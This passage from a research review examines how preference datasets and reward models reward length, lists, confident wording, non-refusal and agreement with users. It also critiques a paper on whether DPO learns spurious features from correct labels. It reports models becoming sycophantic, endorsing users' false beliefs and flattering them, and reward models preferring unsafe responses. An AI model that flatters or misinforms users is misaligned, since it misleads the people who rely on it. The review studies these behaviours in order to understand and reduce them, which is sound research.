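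*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) extends the evidence beyond Markdown, reporting strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis among human evaluators, GPT-4 and the reward models then top-ranked on RewardBench. It also found that biased pairs making up less than 1% of the data could give a reward model a significant formatting preference. Formatting may therefore do harm even when its weighted effect across a whole dataset is low.

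### Confident wording

In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering lowers the win rate by 14 points and occurs in 23% of pairs. Its weighted effect of 3.2 is the largest among the named features. Engaging with a violent or illegal request also lowers the win rate by 14 points, but it occurs in only 9% of pairs, so its weighted effect is 1.3. The dataset was built to train models to be both helpful and harmless, yet it contains more evidence against sounding unsure or deflecting than against engaging with these requests. But the named features leave most of the predictable signal in HH-RLHF unexplained, so some form of helpfulness they don't capture may well have a stronger effect than either.

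The description also combines hedged answers, such as "I'm not certain, but the deadline is probably in April", with non-answers, such as "I don't know, why not search the web?" Annotators have good reason to prefer a direct answer to a non-answer, but a reward model may learn to penalise hedged answers too, even though they give the user an answer and a fair warning that it may be wrong. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk and cite earlier work by Zhou, Hwang, Ren and Sap, who found that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence.

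Other datasets suggest that people object more to the missing answer than to the hedging:

| Dataset | Feature | Effect in points | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Definite opinion instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
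| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language | +3 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Answer that depends on the user's circumstances | +1 | 12% |

PRISM participants marked down uncertainty when it replaced an answer, but they also marked down firm opinions, probably because many of the conversations were about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Chen and colleagues counted the cautionary phrases and caveats in PRISM responses and found almost no relation to the ratings, at 0.05 points per standard deviation. Refusal language and AI disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points. In Community Alignment, telling users that the answer depends on their situation makes almost no difference. The main exception is the Arena figure, which covers disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to third parties. These are often ways of avoiding a question.

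None of these figures shows that confident wording outweighs correctness, even where its effect is large. Testing that would need pairs in which one response is confident and wrong and the other is hesitant and right, and removing prompts with objective answers excludes most of the cases where such pairs could be identified.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. An annotator who carefully follows an instruction to pick the more accurate response may therefore still pick the more assertive one. If researchers then use similar annotators to measure accuracy, they will count part of the effect of assertiveness as accuracy and overestimate the strength of the intended feature.

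### Refusals and off-topic themes

Refusals have the largest effect in Arena, lowering the win rate by 31 points in 16% of pairs. Movva and colleagues read pairs with high values of this feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied with unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. The feature seems to include more than outright refusals, because a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay also lowers the win rate, by 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

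For a developer who wants the policy to refuse dangerous requests, refusal is the intended feature, and Arena voters preferred responses that did not refuse. This is a different problem from a spurious feature outweighing the intended one. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Arena, and it was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2. A model that had failed to learn about safety would have scored near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so this one had learned to prefer unsafe responses.

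Complying with a harmful request subtracts 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 in HH-RLHF, but fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines adds 10 in the Tülu 3 data. A developer who mixes these datasets gives the model contradictory evidence about refusals, and the result will depend partly on how many pairs each dataset contributes.

Refusal can also be a fault in a response. PRISM participants gave lower ratings to responses with refusal language, but the drop was about half as large in conversations about controversial topics. A feature that only detects the words "I can't help with that" can't distinguish a sensible refusal from a needless one.

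Topic effects in Community Alignment are similarly hard to interpret. The 34-point penalty for mentioning sustainability, which affects 13% of pairs, seems to come mostly from off-topic remarks, and other themes follow the same pattern. Leaving out an emphasis on community adds 20 points, leaving out technology adds 19, and offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details subtracts 25. The request for "diverse values" probably led the model to add these themes to answers where users had no use for them. The most preferred feature in the dataset is a direct, practical answer that does not turn the question into an ethical or political one. Much of the penalty on each theme may therefore reflect a preference for relevance.

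Relevance doesn't explain all of the effect of topic. The effect of sustainability varies significantly with annotators' politics and country, which would be less likely if everyone were only objecting to a digression. The dataset shows that topic has a large effect, but not that it has a larger effect than relevance, because the regressions examine one feature at a time and the two features coincide in many pairs.

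### Do readers simply want length and lists?

If people want long answers with lists, a model that provides them has learned something useful. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to search the written comments of PRISM participants, and found a request for a longer answer from 24% of them and for a shorter one from 7%. The true shares are probably higher, since a manual check suggested that the rules found only about a fifth of such requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave less weight to length in their ratings, so the requests reflect a real difference in taste.

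However, these users were reading short answers. The median response in PRISM had 57 words, and wanting more than 57 words is different from wanting 600. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from such pairs may apply the rule far outside the range of lengths that people compared.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives a more general defence of preferring longer responses. It divides a response's quality into desirability, which includes properties such as trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. A judge who values information will then choose longer responses without caring about length itself. This account was developed for GPT-4 as a judge, but it could also apply to people. PRISM participants did rate longer responses as more factual and informative. However, they did not rate responses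 with a higher density of numbers and names, a crude sign of specific content, as more factual. The longer responses may still have contained more information of other kinds, or merely looked as if they did.

Experiments that change the length of an answer have had mixed results. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen an answer, people preferred the longer version only about a third of the time. Yang and colleagues' lawyers usually preferred the longer document, even when the instructions called for a weaker one. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Padding makes a short explanation tedious, but a lawyer expects a memo to cover exceptions and may reasonably suspect that a shorter one has missed something. Neither experiment supports a general preference for or against length.

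The value of length also depends on the prompt. In PRISM, the effect of length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Bu et al., 2025) describes a correction that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly, so the penalty for an extra paragraph can differ between a question about a capital city and a request for a business plan.

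*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes a formal definition that could settle whether length is spurious. Given a fixed list of features, it counts one as spurious if the average true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are held constant. If the list includes completeness, length may turn out to be spurious, because a longer answer that is no more complete is no better. If the list omits completeness, length will partly stand in for it and count as relevant, and the paper acknowledges that this can happen with natural features such as length. The definition usually can't be applied with confidence to published preference data, because nobody has measured completeness pair by pair.

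Disagreement about formatting comes partly from differences between readers. Community Alignment annotators strongly preferred lists on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. The strength of this preference varied between annotators almost twice as much as it did for any other feature, and it differed by age, education and gender. More careful labelling would not remove the disagreement, since both groups may be reporting their tastes accurately. A single policy trained on everyone's votes would learn to write lists even for people who prefer paragraphs.

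## Is agreement with the user a strong signal or a weak one?

Agreement is harder to classify than length or formatting because "yes, that's correct" may be accurate in one conversation and flattery in another. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for cases where a model endorses what the user believes or wants to hear when it should correct them. Agreement can look like a strong or weak signal in preference data, depending largely on whether the measurement separates sycophancy from accurate agreement.

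### Early evidence from HH-RLHF

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from all the features at once. It got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

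Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether a response was chosen, but all the predictors were weak. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, and an authoritative tone sometimes did better than agreement when the researchers left out part of the data or one of the features.

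The feature was also broad. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated or implied. Giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as agreement, and so would confirming a correct date.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested agreement against truth by collecting 266 misconceptions and writing prompts in which the user states one. To get a persuasive response that confirmed the misconception, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored these responses above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare correction gave no explanation, so the 95% reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, though on the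 hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

### Agreement that the user's claim deserves

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, examines only conversations in which the user makes a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid, invalid, contested or in one of four other categories, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model graded 41,783 instances. Community Alignment shows four responses at a time, so the researchers split its comparisons into pairs.

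| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset. Excluding them, the chosen response is the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Dividing the gap by 100 gives the strength that Findeis and colleagues calculate. Agreement in Arena has a strength of about 0.09, slightly below factual correctness and about half that of structured formatting. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and samples.

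Some of the larger gaps occur where agreement is warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap is 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Arena, but annotators were often just choosing the right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, or failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Under this definition, the gap falls to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

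Counting only inappropriate agreement makes the signal rarer, but not necessarily less attractive to annotators. In HH-RLHF, exactly one of the two responses agrees inappropriately in about 15% of pairs, and annotators chose that response 58% of the time, almost the same rate as for agreement in general. The rate was 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The signal is rarer partly because a yes-or-no flag ignores smaller differences on the seven-step scale, and partly because both responses in a pair can have the same fault. The main grader flagged 42% of all responses in a large subset of the HH-RLHF and Arena pairs. When it flags both responses in a pair, the choice between them provides no evidence that the model should have corrected the user.

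People also dislike responses that contradict them without good reason. When only one response in an Arena pair did this, voters chose it about a quarter of the time. So some of the general preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of needless pushback.

The averages hide at least one large exception. When Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or other people, the gap in favour of the more validating response was 23.4 points, larger than the gap for valid factual claims. It was 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Arena gap also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, whereas the HH-RLHF gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only slices with more than 100 pairs, and a slice near that minimum would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The 23.4-point gap probably reflects a real preference,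 but its exact size is uncertain if the slice is small.

The grading is another source of uncertainty. Three graders all found a positive overall gap in every dataset, but any two agreed on which response was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of response pairs. The true preference may therefore be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets partly to what annotators thought they were doing. Arena voters pick a favourite, while Community Alignment annotators take part in a study of values. Community Alignment also used a single model for all four responses, which probably explains many of its ties, but not why the remaining pairs split almost evenly.

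### Validation in personal advice

Users often make no claim that could be checked, as when someone asks how to stop worrying about unanswered texts, but a response can still flatter them. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define this kind of sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the self-image they want to maintain. The eight language models they tested offered emotional validation in 76% of answers to requests for advice, compared with 22% of human answers. The models used indirect language in 87% of answers, compared with 20% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60%.

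Cheng and colleagues then applied the same measures to 1,404 advice queries from preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, or to suggest ways of coping when the situation called for action. People seem to have rewarded a gentler tone rather than weaker advice. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a 2026 version of the work found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in the preferred responses of four datasets.

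Agreement with the user differs only slightly within the preference pairs, but it differs greatly between models and people. Either training can magnify a slight preference, or the behaviour comes mostly from something other than these pairs.

### How optimization magnifies a slight preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show when magnification happens. They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the response's score from the reward model, and let β be the penalty strength from the DPO formula. (The paper uses β for the inverse.) If training reaches the best possible policy, then

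change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

The covariance and the average E are both taken over responses sampled from the starting model. Agreement increases exactly when e^(r/β), a factor that also appears in DPO, is larger on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.

When optimization is weak, meaning that β is large, only the average scores matter. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then

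change in agreement rate ≈ p × (1 − p) × (mean score when agreeing − mean score when correcting) / β

Under the mean-gap condition, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher mean score. Suppose that the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and that annotators choose any endorsement over any correction with a probability of 58%, as in the HH-RLHF pairs with one inappropriate response. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies a score difference of 0.32. With β = 10, agreement rises by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.32 / 10, or 0.7 percentage points. This approximation fails for stronger optimization, but because the score difference is constant here, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exactly e^(0.32/β).

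| Penalty strength β | Multiplier on the odds | Agreement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.38 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 4.95 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 91% |

The annotators' preference is the same in every row. A 58% preference can lead to agreement 91% of the time because the optimal policy moves towards whatever scores higher until the penalty stops it, rather than reproducing the proportions in the data. The result also depends on the starting rate. If the model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, β = 0.2 would raise the rate to 5%, so a model that is very likely to answer correctly before this training is partly protected.

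A few excellent corrections can reverse the result. Suppose all endorsements still score 0.32, but one correction in twenty scores 4 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average only 0.2, so light optimization still slightly favours endorsements. At β = 1, however, the exponential gives the excellent corrections so much weight that agreement falls from 30% to 14%.

A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by drawing N responses from the starting model and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, known as best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove that

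change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while the median response is almost never selected. Best-of-N therefore depends on the ranking of the scores, not the size of the differences. In the 0.32 example, every endorsement ranks above every correction, so best-of-8 endorses the belief unless all eight responses correct it, and the endorsement rate is 94%. Real scores also reflect length, detail and other features, so the two groups would overlap and the effect would usually be smaller.

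### Which choices create the score difference

Only mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it, directly compare agreement with correction. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that annotators choose the endorsement across these pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the difference between the reward model's mean scores for endorsements and corrections. If the choices don't fit, the average and the difference can have opposite signs, but they have the same sign when the average is large enough. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough.

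Endorsements can win most of the comparisons and still have a lower mean score than corrections. Suppose that 95% of endorsements have a 55% chance of beating a correction, and the other 5% are so bad that they have a 1% chance. Endorsements then win 52.3% of the time, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.04, so corrections have the higher mean score. The gaps that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report are based on counts of wins, so a small positive gap doesn't guarantee that a reward model will favour agreement. The 0.32 in the worked example depends on the assumption that every mixed pair had the same odds.

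The bias toward agreement also has no political direction. If annotators prefer responses that endorse the user's views, whether the user is left-wing or right-wing, balancing the two groups of users won't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. They conjecture that in the second case the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the responses. This is hard to test with the three datasets from the Meta study, because annotators in all of them wrote their own prompts. But the near-zero gap in Community Alignment suggests that writing the prompt isn't enough to create a strong bias.

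### What reward models and training runs show

Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreement gets a higher score than accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the language model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

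These reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but scored the false answer higher on a large minority. When the researchers applied best-of-N to a different language model, agreement rose with N on the prompts where the supportive responses had scored higher and fell on the others. An average over all prompts could hide both the rise and the fall.

The 30% to 40% may not measure agreement alone. The supportive instruction barred the model from acknowledging that the user could be wrong, so those responses may also have sounded more confident or encouraging. The researchers also did not control for length. Not every prompt has a fact to correct; in one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

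Sharma and colleagues also got mixed results when they optimized against the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-N reduced two kinds of sycophancy, adopting the user's wrong answer and repeating the user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on the scores, the policy became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work that the user liked. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to sycophancy in some situations and to truth in others, and the outcome also depended on the optimization method.

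An AI judge can introduce the same preference through its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because a judge that stressed them was likely to favour sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to responses that "validate their views". For each value, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model with its rubric and another with a rubric for the opposite value. After 10 steps, the copies trained to stress the values agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). For 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

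The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after public complaints about sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation, as Shapira and colleagues summarise it, was that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. This fits the theory, in which the same preference has a larger effect when training optimises for it more strongly. The episode is good evidence that feedback can make a widely used model conspicuously sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often the agreeing response won in OpenAI's comparisons. It also doesn't show that comparisons were the cause, because a preference signal can also be a rating of a single response, which doesn't compare an endorsement with a correction.

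### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced three small open models through their training stages with three tests of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to imitate sample answers, but before they saw any preference pairs, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase was for Tülu 3, which agreed with users' opinions 84.8% of the time before DPO and 92.0% after. Tülu 3's score fell from 50.9% to 45.1% on a test of whether users could talk it out of correct answers.

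The pairs leaned towards sycophancy by one measure. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and chosen responses scored higher along it than rejected ones in all three model families. The direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the datasets with the highest scores contain many words such as "glad" and "fun".

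Preference training on slightly biased pairs may have only a small effect, because a model that already agrees with the user most of the time can't agree much more often. In the worked example, a model that started at 85% agreement would reach only 89% at β = 1, a rise of 4 points, compared with 7 points for a model that started at 30%.

The origin probably differs between kinds of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Versions that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that models at that early stage often abandoned correct answers, though these models also produced many malformed responses, which makes their behaviour hard to grade.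 Neither result rules out an indirect influence of preference data, because much of the sample text that the open models learned to imitate came from stronger models that had gone through preference training.

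## Would a model learn the spurious feature even if every label were right?

Annotators' tastes explain part of the evidence so far, but Moya and colleagues argue in a paper that more careful labelling wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. They assume that preferences depend only on the intended features, and conclude that DPO still teaches a policy to use spurious ones, however many pairs the developer collects. Their post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), extends the claim to data in which no label favours the worse response.

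This claim doesn't follow from the equation behind it, though the equation is correct. For the simplest kind of unbiased labels, the equation gives the spurious feature a weight of exactly zero. A model can still learn a spurious feature from correct labels, but only if something else also goes wrong.

### Where training comes to rest

Moya and colleagues study a policy whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, so training can change only the weights. Two averages over the preference pairs determine what the policy learns. The mean feature difference is how much higher each feature is, on average, in the chosen response than in the rejected one. The second-moment matrix contains the average product of each two features' differences. Its diagonal entries measure how much each feature varies within pairs, and the other entries measure how strongly the differences in two features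 are related.

During training, each pair pushes the weights towards the features of its chosen response. The push is proportional to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. That probability is 1/2 when the margin is zero, and close to 1/2 − margin/4 when the margin is small. The average push over all pairs is therefore

(β/2) × mean difference − (β²/4) × matrix × weights

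Here the weights are changes from those of the starting model. They stop moving when the two parts balance:

matrix × weights = (2/β) × mean difference

Suppose there is one intended and one spurious feature, each scaled so that its squared difference averages 1. Let m_I and m_S be their mean differences, and let c be the average product of their differences, which is nearly the same as their correlation when the means are small. Solving the two equations gives

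spurious weight = (2/β) × (m_S − c × m_I) / (1 − c²)

The intended weight has the same form, with m_I and m_S exchanged. In the spurious weight, Moya and colleagues call the part that contains m_S "mean bias" and the part that contains c × m_I "correlation leakage". Leakage has a minus sign, so it lowers the spurious weight when the two features tend to occur together and the intended one favours the chosen response. Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for the intended feature that ends up on the spurious one, which makes it sound as if the two parts always add up.

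The table gives three cases with β = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Mean differences (intended, spurious) | Mean bias | Leakage | Spurious weight | Intended weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.04 | +0.107 | −0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.04, 0.02 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.04, 0 | 0 | −0.053 | −0.053 | 0.107 |

If the features are accuracy and formatting, the first policy gives equal weight to both, and the second gives weight only to accuracy, even though formatting favours the chosen response in its training data. The third policy learns to avoid formatting. Well-formatted responses tend to be more accurate in this data, so if they aren't chosen more often overall, annotators must be marking them down for their formatting.

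An average over a whole dataset can hide opposite biases in different subjects, as with formatting in RewardBench 2. Curci and colleagues give the example of the box that mathematicians put around a final answer. A model that can tell the subjects apart may still learn both biases.

### Why unbiased labels give a weight of zero

The second row of the table follows from how annotators choose. Suppose they follow the Bradley-Terry model, give the intended feature a weight of 0.08 and ignore the spurious one. If response A leads B by d on the intended feature, A's chance of being chosen exceeds B's by about 0.04 × d. The chosen response's average lead on the intended feature is then 0.04 times the average of d², or 0.04. Its average lead on the spurious feature is 0.04 times the average product of the two differences, or 0.02. Formatting favours the chosen response exactly as much as its correlation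 with accuracy implies, and leakage subtracts the same amount.

More generally, when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO recovers their weights divided by β, even if the margins aren't small. This is because logistic regression with unlimited data finds the weights that produced the labels, provided that the labels came from a weighted sum of the features it has. The first row is what annotators would produce if they gave accuracy and formatting a weight of 0.053 each.

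These labels are right only in that they are unbiased. With a weight of 0.08, annotators choose a response that is better by one unit just 52% of the time. In the post, every label is assumed to pick the better response, which is a stricter condition. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, such labels give mean differences of about 0.80 and 0.40. Their ratio is unchanged, so the equation still gives a spurious weight of zero.

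Error-free labels do violate another assumption of the analysis, that margins are well below 1. In this example they would average about 1.3 at the resting point. Changing β makes no difference, because a smaller β produces proportionally larger weights. With the exact loss there is no resting point, since increasing the intended weight always reduces the loss. At any finite intended weight, adding a little spurious weight also reduces the loss, but the best amount shrinks towards zero as the intended weight grows. If training ends before then, the model keeps some preference for formatting.

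### How the paper handles the cancellation

According to Moya and colleagues' theorem, a spurious feature's weight is "generically" nonzero if the feature has a nonzero mean difference or correlates with an intended feature. In the appendix, they acknowledge that "exact cancellation" would make the weight zero, but they set this case aside because it has measure zero, meaning that someone who picked the mean differences and correlations at random would almost never get exact cancellation.

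If the labels depend only on the intended feature, the mean differences are tied to the correlations rather than picked at random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this relationship is exactly the one that produces the cancellation. The proof excludes this case, even though the paper's assumption about annotators naturally leads to it. The researchers say that their theory doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, which is true of the equation. But the equation takes the mean differences as given, whether they came from correct labels or biased ones.

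The main linear experiment doesn't test the claim either. Its simulated annotators respond to the full feature difference, including the spurious features, so a model that learns those features is copying the annotators.

According to its listed settings, a second linear experiment drew its labels from the intended features alone, with a correlation of 0.75 between intended and spurious features. When the researchers reversed that correlation in the test data, accuracy levelled off just below 50%. With such labels it should have stayed above 50%, because even a model that weighted the features in proportion to their mean differences, at 1 to 0.75, would have relied more on the intended features than on the reversed ones. The spurious features probably carried some further information about the labels that the listed settings leave out.

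The researchers acknowledge the small-margin assumption and track the margins during training to see where it holds. Their approximation of the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. For larger margins, they add a correction that improves the predictions, but it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so zero weights stay zero.

### Biased labels

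The cancellation fails most simply when annotators reward the spurious feature itself. The mean difference in formatting between chosen and rejected responses is then larger than formatting's correlation with accuracy implies. In the first row of the table, half of the 0.04 mean difference comes from that correlation and half from annotators' taste for formatting. A developer who looked only at the mean difference would count both halves as bias.

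In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one of the researchers repeated that a model would put weight on what looks good even if the labels perfectly matched what is good. A commenter answered with a different case, in which annotators choose whatever looks good at a glance, and looking good has a correlation of 0.8 with being good. The model then puts nearly all its weight on looking good, because that predicts the labels best. The researcher agreed. The two-feature calculation also supports the commenter's example, but it supports the researcher's earlier claim only if one of the problems below is also present.

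### An intended feature that the model sees poorly

Suppose the labels are as unbiased as in the second row, but the model can measure accuracy only with random error that varies as much as accuracy itself. The mean differences are still 0.04 and 0.02, but the average squared difference of the measured accuracy rises from 1 to 2. The equations now give accuracy a weight of 0.034 and formatting a weight of 0.023. The model has to use formatting to predict the labels as well as possible, because formatting provides information about accuracy that the measurement misses.

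This is probably what happened in the paper's test on a neural network. Moya and colleagues gave each simulated response a quality score, hidden from the network, and drew the labels from that score alone. The network received a scrambled mixture of ten causal features, ten spurious features and one extra shortcut. Each causal feature was the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, while the shortcut's noise was only 0.15. Averaging all ten causal features would leave noise of about 0.32, so the shortcut alone predicted quality better than all ten together.

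The network learned the spurious features, as any good predictor would have. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. On test pairs in which the researchers had reversed the correlations, accuracy was near 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It stayed there as the researchers increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

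The experiment is good evidence that unbiased labels can teach a spurious feature and that more of the same data may not help. But the result depends on the spurious feature being easier to detect than the intended ones. This is realistic for language models, which can detect headings far more reliably than factual errors.

In some datasets, the text leaves out part of the intended feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *Selective Tie Learning* that mean bias and leakage teach spurious features when preferences depend only on the intended ones. In one of their tasks, a model chooses between two hotels whose value depends on price, distance, star rating and a fixed noise term for each hotel. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, vary with the total value. If the description doesn't include the noise term, those fields are the model's only evidence about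 it, so it is reasonable for a model trained on correct labels to use them.

A model can also measure the intended feature perfectly but in the wrong form. Suppose the more accurate response leads by one point in half the pairs and by three points in the rest. Regardless of the lead, the more accurate response has bullet points 70% of the time, and the other response has them 30% of the time. Annotators ignore bullet points and choose the more accurate response 55% of the time, whether it leads by one point or three. With β = 1, the fitted weights are 0.074 for each point of accuracy and 0.035 for bullet points.

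A weighted sum gives a three-point lead in accuracy three times the margin of a one-point lead, but annotators treat the two alike. Bullet points are just as strongly associated with the better response whether the lead is one point or three, so giving them some weight improves the fit. If the model had a feature that showed only which response was more accurate, the weight on bullet points would be zero.

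The assumption of fixed features matters because a real language model can improve its features during training. If it became better at detecting errors, formatting would be less useful to it, but it could equally become better at detecting formatting. Moya and colleagues acknowledge in the post that training may change how a model represents features. They suggest that a short training run mostly reweights features the model already has, since that is probably the easiest way to reduce the loss. This seems plausible for small amounts of preference training, but it also means that a model that starts out poor at detecting errors will probably stay that way.

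### What more data can fix

Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after deployment into two parts. One is estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of training pairs and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The other is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the deployment data. More pairs from the same source don't change this gap, because they have the same mean differences and the same second-moment matrix.

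More data therefore removes the spurious weight only if its true value is zero. In the two-feature example, random variation in a sample of 2,000 pairs shifts the estimated weight by about 0.05 in either direction, so a developer could easily confuse the first row of the table, where the true value is 0.053, with the second, where it is zero. With 128,000 pairs the variation is about 0.006, and the estimates are clearly different, settling near 0.053 in the first case and near zero in the second.

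Even a permanent weight on a spurious feature may do no harm. Moya and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, performance changes only if the spurious feature's mean difference changes between training and deployment. If well-formatted answers are better as often in deployment as they were in training, a preference for formatting does little harm. Policy training makes that less likely, because a policy rewarded for formatting will add it to bad answers too.

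### Stopping too early

The resting point describes training that has run to completion. At the start, when all the margins are zero, the average push on each weight is proportional to that feature's mean difference alone. In the second row of the table, the mean difference is 0.04 for the intended feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, so the spurious feature begins with half the weight of the intended one. Leakage brings its weight back down only later in training.

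With gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, the spurious weight peaks at about 0.015 after a little over 40 steps, when the intended weight is 0.049. The spurious weight takes about 260 steps to fall to a tenth of its peak. If training stopped at step 40, the model would have learned to favor formatting even though every label was correct.

One run in the paper's appendix looks much like this. The simulated annotators used only the intended features, and the total spurious weight rose above its predicted value, then slowly fell. It was still above the prediction when training ended after 15,000 small steps. The researchers attribute this to margins that had grown too large for their approximation. Another possible explanation is that the spurious weight was still falling toward zero. Both explanations could hold, because the push from each pair changes more slowly when margins are large.

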